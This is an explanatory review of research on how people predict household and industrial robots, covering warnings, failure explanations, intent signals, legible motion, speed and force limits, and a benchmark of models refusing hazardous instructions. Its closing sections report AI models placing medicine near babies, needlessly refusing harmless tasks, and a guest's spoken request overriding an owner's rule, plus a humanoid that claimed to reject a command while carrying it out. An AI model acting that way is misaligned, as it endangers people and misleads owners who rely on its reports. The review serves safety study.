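Telling people not to expect too much takes little effort. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave 24 people either high or low expectations of one of two robot pets, the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. This changed people's initial beliefs about what the robot could do. Those given lower expectations were less disappointed afterwards and rated the robot as more competent.

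The researchers had considered the opposite result possible, because people often see what they expect to see. The study had only about six people for each combination of robot and description, so the result needs repeating. It also concerns disappointment and opinions, so it doesn't show whether people who think better of a robot because they expected little of it are better at predicting what it will do.

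A robot can also warn users about a specific task. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010), 317 people read a story about someone who asks a robot for a Coke. In most versions, the robot brings a Sprite. In half of these, it first warns the person that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas."

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Right drink | Wrong drink, no warning | Wrong drink after a warning |
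| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot | 3.81 | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Robot's competence | 4.01 | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Chris's satisfaction | 4.64 | 2.33 | 2.52 (not significant) |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 4.61 | 2.94 | 2.97 (not significant) |

The warning restored about a quarter of the lost trust, but readers thought Chris was hardly more likely to use the robot again. They were judging a fictional person's reaction to a drink in a story, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a real kitchen.

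It is debatable whether people should trust a robot more after such a mistake. The warning was accurate, so Chris has some reason to believe what the robot says about its own limits, but no more reason than before to believe that it can find a Coke. A single trust rating combines these two beliefs. A researcher could have separated them by asking which can the robot would bring next time.

In some versions of the story, the robot also apologised, gave Chris the drink for free, or offered to try again and look at a picture of a Coke. The apology raised ratings of competence. The offer to try again did not significantly raise ratings of trust or competence, but it made readers think Chris would be more willing to use the robot again. It was also the only response that could help the robot bring the right can.

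The kitchen-chore study is still the best evidence on whether warnings improve predictions, and it found that describing possible failures did not significantly improve people's forecasts. But someone who has heard that a robot confuses cans can check the label before opening one, even if she cannot predict how often the robot will make that mistake.

A vague warning can also make people expect too little. If a robot picks the right can from the fridge 95% of the time, the warning "it might be hard" is true but probably leaves the user too pessimistic. Someone with a bad knee might then limp to the fridge instead of sending the robot.

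### Explaining a failure afterwards

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what an explanation should contain to help people deal with a robot's failure. People without technical training saw a simulated robot fail while moving an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and then had to identify the cause and a solution. One group got no explanation, and the others each got one of four kinds.

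| What the explanation included | Example when something hides the object |
| --- | --- |
| The failed action | It could not find the object |
| The failed action and the reason | It could not find the object because something is hiding it |
| The last successful action and the failed one | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All of these | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something is hiding it |

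People did best with the fullest explanation. The reason for the failure is probably the most useful part, because an owner told only that the robot "could not find the object" doesn't know whether to turn on a light, bring the milk closer or move a cereal box out of the way. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) describes a similar comparison, in which people were significantly better at choosing a remedy when the explanation gave the reason than when it named only the failed action or when they got no explanation.

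In a second experiment, Das and colleagues replaced their handwritten explanations with ones generated by a model. These worked just as well, even in a simulated office that was not in the model's training data.

These are good results for repair, but they have limits. Das and colleagues chose failures that an ordinary user could understand and fix, such as an object out of reach. They also assumed that the robot's plan was sound, so the explanations did not have to cover misunderstood requests. Finally, a robot has to detect a failure before it can explain it, so it cannot explain one when it wrongly registers the job as finished.

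An owner who learns that the robot cannot find hidden objects might predict that it will fail again and move the cereal box before her next request. Das and colleagues measured whether people could identify the cause and remedy of a failure in front of them, which does not show whether they would anticipate the next one.

People don't always act differently when they diagnose a problem better. In the medication study, the robot's explanation changed whom people blamed for the conflict over the time but had no significant effect on whether they followed the robot.

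### Correcting one false belief

An explanation can be true but fail to correct the user's mistake. For example, explaining how a robot's gripper works does not help a user who wrongly thinks the robot has seen her mug. Besch and colleagues designed a method for their wheelchair-mounted arm that is meant to find the mistaken belief behind a user's question and correct only that belief.

1. The user asks why something is not possible, for example "Why can't you grasp the purple mug?" A language model picks out the action and the object. Her question implies that she thinks the robot can see the mug and grasp it, so the software does not need a complete model of her beliefs.
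2. The software checks whether the robot's database contains such an object. If it does not, the robot tells her so and the search ends.
3. It checks whether the robot could carry out the action right now. If so, the robot tells her that it can.
4. It checks whether the cameras have located the mug. If they have not, the robot says that it cannot find the mug.
5. It searches the list of blocked actions. If grasping the mug is on the list, the robot names the condition that is missing. If it is not, the robot says that nobody has trained it to do this.
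6. The user can accept the explanation or object to it. If she says "But the microwave is open!", the software corrects its record of the microwave. If she says that the mug is on the table, a model that interprets images looks for it in the camera picture and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that does not work, the software adds the mug to its records and the robot asks her to steer the arm towards it.

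The last step matters because the user may be right and the robot wrong. An explanation alone would only help her understand why the robot is behaving badly.

Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded situations, running each three times in simulation. The robot correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right about missing conditions 78.8% of the time, and 78.1% of its suggestions for recovering were correct. Many of the errors came from odd names in its records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was stored under the name of an IKEA product, and the language model sometimes misidentified it as an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on missing conditions to 92.4%.

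These figures describe the robot's answers, not the user's understanding. The researchers asked the questions themselves and say a user study is still needed. A user who believes a wrong explanation will still have a false belief about the robot, though a different one.

The user's corrections can also be wrong. If she tells the software that the arm is holding the thermos when it is not, the software will update its record and may allow the arm to pour. She may notice the mistake because she steers the arm jointly with the software, but a robot that works alone would need to check her correction before acting on it.

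The method also works only when somebody asks a question. It can help a user who wonders why her robot will not pick up a mug, but not a visitor who wrongly assumes that the arm cannot reach his chair, because he has no reason to ask.

### Do explanations make people confident without making them accurate?

A plausible explanation may make people feel that they understand a robot without helping them predict what it will do. The clearest example is the care-centre tutorial, which made staff more confident about features it had not explained. In the kitchen-chore study, several kinds of information also made people feel better informed but did not significantly improve their predictions.

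An explanation might even make people think better of the ability that has just failed. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) showed 415 online participants a robot doing well or badly in a restaurant, then a video of the same robot making mistakes in a museum. In some museum videos, the robot apologised after each mistake and gave a reason.

One of the robots was Furhat, a stationary robot with a projected face. Two of its three explanations were about something it had failed to perceive. After talking over a visitor, it said that his voice had been too low for it to recognise that he was still speaking. After looking the wrong way, it said that he was too far away for it to tell where he was. People who heard the explanations still rated Furhat's ability to perceive and interpret things higher than people who did not hear them.

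The evidence for this effect is weak. These ratings did not differ significantly in the overall comparison of the four groups who saw Furhat, and the effect appeared only when the researchers compared pairs of groups. Explanations made no significant difference for Pepper, a humanoid on wheels. Pepper also dropped an object, so its body may not be the reason its results differed from Furhat's.

Participants who had seen Furhat do badly in the restaurant were more satisfied with its explanations than those who had seen it do well (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5). But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people can predict what a robot will do. The researchers could have asked participants what Furhat would do with the next quiet visitor. Anyone who had listened to the explanation could have guessed that it would interrupt.

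Explanations can still improve accuracy. The people who saw Das and colleagues' simulated robot got better at finding causes and remedies, and those who had both the video and the display in Hindemith and colleagues' experiment explained more failures correctly. The puzzle teachers improved without feeling that they understood the robot better, so either accuracy or confidence can improve without the other.

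The successful explanations all addressed the user's immediate problem and pointed to something the user could check or do. This may be why they worked, but the pattern is plausible, not established, because the experiments used different robots and measured different things.

The harm from false confidence depends on how people act on it. Suppose a robot drops 40% of the wine glasses it carries, and its owner lets it carry them only if she is at least 80% sure it will succeed. If she is 60% sure, she carries them herself, but if an explanation makes her 85% sure without improving the robot, she lets it carry them and loses about four in every ten. To find out whether an explanation has this effect, a researcher would have to ask her before and after it what the robot will do and how sure she is, and include some tasks that the explanation did not mention.

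## Do signals and previews of the robot's next action help?

An owner who knows how her robot works still has to work out what it will do in a particular situation. A display or signal can help by showing what the robot can see, which way it will turn or what its arm is about to do. Some displays improve people's guesses, and several signals change how people walk around a robot. For other displays and signals, the only evidence so far is that people trust the robot more or feel safer.

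### Showing what the robot can see

People see across more than 180 degrees, but many robots' cameras cover less than 60. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people overlooked this difference and expected a robot to hand over a cup outside its view. Wang and colleagues then tested four ways of showing people the limits of a robot's view.

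Forty-one participants, aged 18 to 30, built a toy aeroplane with screws and screwdrivers that lay in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees horizontally. If participants thought Pepper could see the part they needed, they asked for it. Otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they had guessed right.

Participants wore a headset that could add four kinds of images to their view of the room. One made Pepper's eyes look so deep-set that the sockets seemed to block everything outside the camera's view. The others put blocks beside the eyes, ran triangular panels from the eyes to the table, or placed markers on the table where the camera's view ended. Everyone worked with no added images, with the sockets and with the blocks, and then with either the panels or the markers.

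| Display | Correct guesses | Average time | Confidence (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 9.6 s | 5.7 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 9.5 s | 5.3 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.6 s | 6.2 |
| Deep eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 11.0 s | 5.6 |
| Markers on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11.4 s | 5.9 |

Each person made only one guess per display. The markers' lead over no display is unlikely to be due to chance, but their lead over the sockets or the panels could be. Only two more people guessed right with the blocks than with no display. Wang and colleagues conclude that all four displays improved accuracy, but they compared people's accuracy with a coin toss rather than with the same people's guesses without a display.

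A coin toss is also too low a baseline here. Pepper could always see two of the four parts and could see a third about half the time, so someone who asked Pepper for every part would have been right about 62.5% of the time, and participants without a display did hardly better.

People were about as sure of their guesses in every condition, including the one with no display. The four people whom the panels misled were especially sure, at 6.5 out of 7. They thought the panels marked the area Pepper could see, when they marked the area it could not. The headset adds light to the wearer's view and cannot hide a real object, so the panels looked like two see-through cones coming out of Pepper's eyes. One participant thought the robot could see a screwdriver because "the flare illuminated" it. A headset that shows the room through cameras could draw solid panels, which might avoid the mistake.

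The markers were slower to use than the panels, probably because nothing connected them to the robot's eyes. One participant worked out what the markers were for by imagining their own arms as the walls.

It is unclear how well this would work at home. Few people wear a headset at home, and the one in the experiment could display images across only 43 degrees, less than Pepper's field of view, so participants had to move along the table to see everything. The parts and Pepper's head also stayed still. A home robot that looks around would need markers that move with its gaze, and an object that has left its view may still be in its memory. The markers also show only where the camera points, so the robot may not recognise a glass in the middle of the marked area.

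The deep eye sockets are the most practical of the four because a manufacturer could build them into the robot's head. Wang and colleagues also mention a phone or tablet interface that marks the area a robot can physically reach, which could help a visitor decide where to put a chair near a robot arm.

### Movement that gives away the goal

A robot can also show what it is about to do by the way it moves, which needs no extra equipment. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what a person would expect if she already knew the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets someone who does not know the goal work it out early.

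Suppose two mugs stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. The shortest path runs nearly straight ahead at first, so an observer can't yet tell which mug the arm will take. A legible path swings out to the right from the start. It is longer and looks a little odd to someone who asked for that mug, but it lets an observer rule out the other one sooner.

To plan such a path, the software needs a guess about what the observer is thinking. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use a formula that follows earlier work by Dragan and colleagues. For the two mugs, it becomes

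$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{-C_R/\lambda}}{e^{-C_R/\lambda} + e^{-C_L/\lambda}}$$

Here $C_R$ and $C_L$ measure how badly the movement so far fits a reach for the right or the left mug, and $\lambda$ is how inattentive the observer is. With invented numbers, if the direct path fits the left mug worse than the right by 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the observer is 73% sure the robot is reaching for the right mug. If a curved path raises that difference to 0.3, she is 95% sure. If she is looking at her phone and $\lambda$ rises to 0.3, she drops back to 73%. In this model, a robot has to exaggerate its movements more for people who are paying less attention.

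Dragan and colleagues tested legibility on people who only watched recordings of a robot reaching for objects. According to Goyal and colleagues, participants saw the first part of each reach, predicted which object the robot was going for, and rated their confidence. Motion counted as more legible if people made correct and confident predictions earlier.

That suits someone sitting and watching a robot arm, but when a person walks towards a robot, both are moving. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide for two experiments. Participants walked back and forth, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly drove the other way. The robot's movements could reveal its destination, which side it would pass on, or neither. In the first experiment, 45 people encountered all five versions of the robot. In the second, another 45 encountered three of them while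 listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone.

The researchers measured how early each encounter was settled. They counted the seconds from when the person and the robot got on course, and stayed on course, to pass at least 0.8 metres apart until they were closest.

| What the movement revealed | Settled before passing, attentive | Settled before passing, distracted | Robot's share of the avoiding, attentive |
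| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side, reinforcing whichever was emerging | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 23% |
| Side, chosen to suit the person | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 19% |
| Side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | not tested | 18% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | not tested | 9% |

Revealing the destination was useless because everyone already knew the robot was going to the other end of the hallway. The clearest way to show that destination was to drive straight toward it, which meant driving straight at the person. Participants said this robot ignored where they were.

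Robots that revealed which side they would take also made people speed up and slow down less as they walked. Among distracted people, this difference was significant for only one of the two versions tested. Distracted people rated all the robots about the same, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the benefit.

It is less certain that people predicted these robots better. A robot that swerves early makes passing easier partly by getting out of the way, and the robots that showed which side they would take did more of the avoiding. The best evidence that people were reading the signal comes from the version that chose a side at random, because it did not adapt to them and had an even chance of choosing the side people don't normally use. When the researchers asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ between versions. But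 that question was about the destination, which was never in doubt, and the researchers did not ask which side the robot would take.

Legible motion may be most useful when a person and a robot share control, as with the wheelchair-mounted arm. The software predicts which object the user is reaching for, but the user cannot see this prediction. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), an arm exaggerated its movement towards the predicted object, which let users see the prediction and avoid intervening when it was correct. Their effort fell by 27% with a real arm and 47% in simulation.

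### Arrows, lights and beeps

Warehouse workers judge mobile robots mainly by how they move, and they have also asked for turn signals and beeps. In *A literature review on safety perception and trust during human-robot interaction*, Haney and Liang reviewed 50 experiments on mobile robots, including 16 on ways of announcing a movement. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) compared a blinking light with an animated face that turned towards the lane the robot was about to take. In *Case Study Evaluation of an Auditory Alert for an Autonomous Mobile Robot*, Haney, Cheng and Haas tested an alert sound on nine people who were carrying boxes.

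| Signal | What people did | What people said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow projected on the floor | Hesitated less | Robot clearer and more likable, people more comfortable |
| Forklift's intentions projected on the floor | Began to step aside 2.01 m away, not 1.40 m | Predictability rated 62% higher |
| Blinking turn signal, not explained | 11 of 11 came into conflict with the robot | No significant difference from the face |
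| Face turning towards the lane | 8 of 16 came into conflict with the robot | No significant difference from the light |
| Three beeps before the robot moves | Walked about 3.5% slower | Trust up from 75 to 84 out of 100, surprise unchanged |

The projections have the most consistent support. An arrow on the floor shows where the robot is about to go, so people don't have to infer its path from a light on its body. The markers on Pepper's table had the same advantage. LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues found something similar when they compared three light signals and three movement signals from a robot that shared a tabletop with a person. According to the project's page, *Robot Intent Signaling*, the light closest to the workspace tended to be the most noticeable and the least confusing.

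The direction of the effect matters more than the exact distances, which differed between experiments. In a second forklift experiment, people stepped aside at 2.72 metres with a projection and 2.01 metres without one, so those who saw no projection reacted as early as those who saw one in the first experiment.

Results on lights conflict. Haney and Liang cite two studies in which turn signals helped people understand a robot and made them more comfortable, but in the hallway test by Hart and colleagues the light seems to have had no effect. This is partly because their test was much harder. The robot always moved to its left, while people in North America usually step to their right, so the two ended up in the same lane unless the person understood the signal and went against habit. In trial runs with this design, the person and the robot had come into conflict every time. A light could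 easily look helpful in an easier test where people would have avoided the robot anyway.

Participants also had very little time between the signal and the turn. The robot signalled when it was 4 metres away and turned at 2.75 metres. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second would cover those 1.25 metres in about a second even if the robot stood still, and the light blinked only twice a second.

Familiarity probably matters too. The same laboratory had already found that people did not understand the light when they first saw it. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) reports that seeing the robot use the light once beforehand was enough for people to understand it without instruction. A blinking light on a robot's left could mean "I am going this way" or "you go this way", and watching the robot turn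 once shows which is meant. According to Haney and Liang, participants in that study got in the robot's way less often but reported no difference in comfort or communication.

The animated face needed no demonstration, perhaps because people already use glances to work out who goes where. In a busy university hallway, two of the researchers walked towards strangers while looking either where they were going or the opposite way. They came into conflict with 30% of the strangers when they looked where they were going and 49% when they looked the opposite way. The comparison between the face and the light is not quite fair, though, because the face appeared on a 21.5-inch screen on the front of the robot, and the researchers removed the screen when they tested the light. The large screen may have caught people's attention whatever was on it.

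By contrast, eyes on a robot arm improved people's predictions only after researchers explained the eyes. People have years of practice reading faces in corridors, but hardly any reading a face on an industrial arm.

Hart and colleagues cite two other experiments that bear more directly on prediction. In one, people watched videos of a robot approaching a T-junction and were better at telling which branch it would take when its head turned towards its future path. In the other, lights around the base of a drone helped people work out its direction quickly. But gaze has to point somewhere useful to help. Virtual walkers who simply made eye contact with participants did not help them avoid a collision.

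The evidence is weakest for sound. The nine box carriers rated the robot as more predictable with the beeps, even though it moved at the same point in every trial with or without them. Their ratings of surprise did not change. They felt more time pressure with the beeps (13.5 against 9.7 on a 20-point scale), which is a drawback in a job that already rushes people. Haney and colleagues suggest that other tones might be less stressful. In two earlier studies in the review, adding a sound to a turn signal or a projected arrow made no difference to how predictable the robot seemed.

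The beeps also signaled only that the robot would move, not where. When a machine has been standing still, the most important thing to know may be that it is about to move. The alarm on the forklift that killed a dock coordinator warned of an obstruction, but not that the forks would come down once he removed it.

### Previews of a whole action

An arrow is enough to show where a robot that only drives will go. A robot arm can hit someone with its elbow while its gripper is nowhere near them, so people need to see the arm's whole path. A headset can show that path in the room before the arm moves, using a see-through moving copy of the arm. Wang and colleagues report that people in a study by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2020) did their task faster and more accurately when they saw planned arm movements in a headset than on an ordinary flat display. This is probably because people wearing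 a headset can see directly whether the path crosses an object in the room, such as a coffee cup, while people looking at a screen have to work out where the path lies.

Such a preview requires the robot to have a complete plan. Many factory arms have one, but a robot run by a vision-language-action model has computed only its next short burst of movement. Any preview beyond that is a forecast, which may be wrong if someone moves the cup.

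Another kind of preview comes long before the action. Before an owner lets a robot loose in the kitchen, the manufacturer could show her what it does in a handful of situations where the choice matters. Random clips would mostly show it doing something harmless. One way to pick better ones is to score each situation $s$ by how much depends on the robot's choice:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

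$Q(s,a)$ is how well action $a$ is expected to turn out in situation $s$. Suppose a robot folding a towel can start from the left ($Q = 0.90$) or the right ($Q = 0.88$). The score is the difference, 0.02, so the clip is not worth watching. If the robot is carrying hot soup and a toddler appears in the doorway, stopping has a $Q$ of 0.95 and walking on has a $Q$ of 0.10. The score is then 0.85, and the owner should see what the robot does.

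The method can miss the situations that matter most. If the scores come from the robot's own software and that software does not register toddlers, it will score walking on as highly as stopping, and the method will not select the clip. A robot trained purely by imitation may have no such scores. People would then have to choose the situations, as the Google DeepMind researchers did when they generated the video of a robot touching a person's hand while grabbing a block.

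A few clips can also reassure people too much. If a robot would keep walking in one out of ten situations like the one with the toddler, there is about a 35% chance that ten clips would show no mistake. Because small changes in a room can disrupt these models, a robot that stops correctly in the demonstration kitchen may not stop in the owner's.

### Video of what the robot expects

Some newer robot models predict a short video of the next few moments along with the robot's movements. In principle, an owner could watch the video and object before the arm moves. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) tested in *GreenWAM* how closely such videos match what happens. Their model, from the Russian company Sber, did 50 simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks. Each time it planned its next movements, they compared the predicted pictures with those from the robot's camera after it had moved.

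In scenes like those in its training, the model succeeded in 87% of attempts on the benchmark, and the videos were mostly accurate, even when the robot failed. The researchers reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures, and in 19 of them the video had correctly shown the mistake beforehand, such as a block that the gripper never released, blocks stacked in the wrong order, or an object dropped beside its target. The robot went ahead because nothing in the system checked the video against the request, but a person watching the video might have stopped it.

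In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, however, the model succeeded in only 48% of attempts. Its success rate there fell from 85% in the attempts with the most accurate videos to 27% in those with the least accurate, which made up a third of all attempts. Of 20 failures, 13 came from how the model perceived the changed scene. In some of these, the video didn't match what happened. In others, the video correctly showed the robot grasping the wrong object, so an attentive owner could have caught the mistake. Sidorov and colleagues do not say how many failures were of each kind.

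So the videos are most trustworthy in a familiar room, where the owner needs them least. After she moves house or buys a new tablecloth, the robot may knock over a tower of blocks despite having shown her a convincing video of a block landing on it.

A mismatch between the predicted video and what happens can warn that the robot may fail. In changed scenes, attempts whose videos were accurate over the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those whose videos were poor. A robot could compare each prediction with what its camera then records and alert the owner when the two diverge. The alert would come too late if the robot dropped a glass in the first second, but it would come before most of a long chore was done.

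No one watched the videos in these tests, so we don't know whether people would spot the mistakes. Each video shows only the next few seconds of movement, and the robot would have to pause to give anyone time to object. An owner who had to approve every few seconds of a chore would gain little from having the robot do it. Pausing only before steps that could break or hurt something would be more bearable, but the robot would have to identify those steps.

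### What signals cost

Every signal competes for attention with whatever the person is doing. In one of the forklift studies, people looked more at a blinking arrow than at a steady one or a line, but stepped aside no earlier. The problem grows with the number of robots. Haney and Liang found only one experiment with several mobile robots at once, and its participants worried about noticing all three robots. Nearly all the experiments in the review took place in laboratories, and only one was a field study with experienced workers. A beep that is easy to notice in a quiet room may go unnoticed in a warehouse full of beeping machines. Legible motion has an advantage because people have to watch where the robot is going anyway.

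A signal can also make people less careful. The review describes a wearable device that vibrated to tell people when a robot was giving way. They then walked in front of the robot and expected it to slow down, even when it was driving aggressively. People who got no message tended to pass behind the robot or keep well clear. The message was useful as long as it was true. If it is true 99% of the time, a worker who always trusts it and crosses a robot's path 200 times a day will, about twice a day, step in front of a robot that is not giving way.

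Signals may become wrong even when the robot is working properly. An arrow showing the robot's route can become false moments after it appears if a pallet blocks the aisle and the robot changes course. The designer then has to choose between keeping the robot on its announced path, which may be slower, and letting the arrow change often, which leads people to ignore it.

Finally, most people near a robot did not choose it and may not see its display. If the owner's headset shows that the arm is about to swing left, a friend standing on the left without a headset won't see the warning. Wang and colleagues suggest projecting the edges of the robot's view onto the table from above, which would let everyone see them. But lights and projections still wouldn't help blind people, nor would beeps help deaf people.

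Signals that everyone can perceive still have to make sense to people who have never encountered them before. One demonstration was enough to teach people the turn signal, but Hart and colleagues point out that the robot has to recognise that a person is new and find an opportunity to turn in front of her before she needs to understand the signal. A hospital visitor who first meets a robot cart at a blind corner will not have had that demonstration.

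## Can limits on the robot prevent harm when people predict wrongly?

If a hospital's robot cart always slows down at blind corners, a visitor who has never seen one is safer there whether she expects it to stop, expects it to turn, or doesn't know it exists. A limit like this makes wrong predictions less dangerous, whereas explanations and signals are meant to correct them. Limits are easiest to justify for preventing collisions, because the physics is simple. They are less reliable against hazards such as fire and poisoning, which depend on what the robot is carrying and what is nearby.

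### Speed, force and distance

A cap on speed softens any impact as well as shortening the robot's stopping distance. Suppose an arm with moving mass $m$ hits someone at speed $v$, and the body gives way like a spring of stiffness $k$. If all the arm's energy goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

In an invented example with an effective mass of 10 kg and a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak collision force is about 316 newtons at 1 m/s and 79 newtons at 0.25 m/s.

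This formula describes a bump, but an arm that traps a hand against a table can keep pushing after it has slowed down, so engineers also cap the force of its motors. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, defines the two kinds of contact separately. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge can be dangerous at the same speed when holding a knife.

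Another approach is to prevent contact by keeping the robot slow enough to stop in time. The stopping distance worked out earlier for a warehouse robot covered only the robot's own movement, but a person may keep walking towards it while it brakes. Rearranging the speed rule in Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, gives the distance the robot needs:

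$$S = v_h\left(T + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T$ is the robot's reaction time, $a$ is its braking deceleration and $C$ is a safety margin. The example below uses the settings from Parma and colleagues' experiments: a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. In this example, the person and the robot are heading straight for each other.

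| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1.0 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.40 m | 0.88 m |
| Robot moves while it reacts and brakes | 0.05 m | 0.35 m |
| Safety margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 0.70 m | 1.48 m |

Most of the distance allows for the person's movement, so the engineer has to predict how fast people move. If a child runs towards the faster robot at 3 m/s from 1.48 metres away, they will collide before the robot stops.

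This kind of limit can also make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm moving objects near a person whose movements they had recorded. With the standard limit, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps in just over four hours. With a different safety filter that let it swerve around the person, it finished 994. But it strayed far from its path, and the researchers warn that such detours could make a robot hit nearby equipment or confuse the people working with it. They prefer a filter that slows the arm and lets it swerve only within set bounds, which cut its average deviation from the path by 63%.

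These figures measure productivity and accuracy, not injuries, but they suggest that the slowest arm may be the easiest to predict because it never leaves its path. A speed cap may also make a robot less startling, since people in the virtual warehouse were most surprised by a fast robot when they came around a corner.

### Forbidden areas and permitted tasks

An owner who doesn't want a robot in the nursery can mark the room as off limits. This protects the baby whatever a visitor believes about the robot, as long as the robot tracks its own location correctly and the visitor can't change the rule.

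The second condition is harder to meet with a robot that takes spoken requests. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a guest asking a robot to enter a room that the homeowner has closed to it. Most vision-language-action models have no protected input for the homeowner's rule, so it may carry no more authority than the guest's request. Tsai and colleagues propose giving the model its safety rules through a separate input, with an outside check on who may change them.

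A rule that only the owner can change is still weak if the model can break it. The humanoid that reported rejecting a command while carrying it out had a speed rule in its instructions. A firmer limit would sit between the model and the motors and slow the robot down regardless of the model's output.

Some robots can work out limits from camera images. Tsai and colleagues cite an arm that moved differently when carrying a cup of water than when carrying a dry sponge, and a system that blocked attempts to put a metal cup in a microwave. They also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that drew its own boundaries. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from crossing a correct one, so obeying a boundary seems to be easier than deciding where it should be.

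A manufacturer could also restrict the robot to a list of tested tasks. This would rule out obviously dangerous jobs, such as chopping vegetables beside a toddler. But almost any list would include closing the microwave, which is dangerous if a cat's head is in the way of the door.

### Refusing

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether models refuse instructions that would cause harm. It used 91 simulated scenes, with hazards based on safety standards and insurance surveys. In one scene the robot was told to put a tissue box on a lit burner, and in others it was told to put medicine within a baby's reach.

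Twelve general-purpose models controlled a robot arm with simple commands such as "pick" and "place". In 27.3% of attempts they refused because of the danger, and in 37.4% they caused harm. In most of the rest, they failed at the task. Eight vision-language-action models tried the same scenes but had no way to refuse in words, so Chang and colleagues counted keeping still as a refusal. The table shows six of the 20 models.

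| Model | Called the request risky when asked | Refused | Caused harm | Completed harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| π0.5, with extra training | not asked | 0.0% | 34.6% | 38.9% |

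Qwen3-VL-235B did little harm because it could hardly do anything. Extra training on similar tasks in harmless scenes doubled π0.5's success on the harmless tasks, from 19.4% to 38.9%, but also raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%. A robot that has never hurt anyone may therefore become more dangerous after an update simply because it is more capable.

The first column of the table may overstate how well models recognize dangers they then fail to act on, because Chang and colleagues asked this question only about hazardous requests. A model that called every request risky would have scored 100%.

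It is also unclear how often the models refused needlessly, because the researchers report how many of the 12 harmless tasks each model completed but not how many it refused. The general-purpose models tried each task three times, for 36 attempts each. Gemini 4 Argon failed to complete three attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 failed to complete nine, so they needlessly refused at most 8% and 25% of attempts, respectively.

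The models caused harm most often, in 49.7% of attempts, when the request sounded ordinary and only the picture showed the danger. The rate was 25.2% when the original instruction stated the danger in words. This matters when people misjudge a situation, because an owner who hasn't noticed a danger won't mention it.

The models also handled some hazards better than others. GPT-6 Astra never caused harm in scenes with hot objects near people or pets, but it caused harm in 94.7% of attempts at the poisoning scenes. An owner who saw it refuse to put a hot pan next to a baby would probably trust it with a medicine bottle. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", so it guarded against a collision but not against poisoning.

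Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings raised refusals to 36.6% and cut harm to 30.4%. Chang and colleagues report this effect only for hazardous scenes, so the reminder may also have made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

All of these results come from simulation. The simulator cannot simulate burns or poisoning, so "harm" means that the objects reached a dangerous arrangement. The instructions said that the home was real, because without that statement the models often called the baby a doll.

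### Asking first

A robot that is unsure can ask its owner to confirm the request or help with it. Asking keeps the robot more useful than refusing does, but it only works if the robot notices that something is wrong. Chang and colleagues found that in 48.7% of the harmful attempts by general-purpose models, the model's written thoughts mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. A robot that asks only when it has noticed a danger would probably not have asked in those cases.

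The robot's question also has to include what the owner has missed. An owner who hasn't seen the cat will say yes to "Shall I close the microwave?" but probably not to "The cat is in the way of the door. Shall I still close it?"

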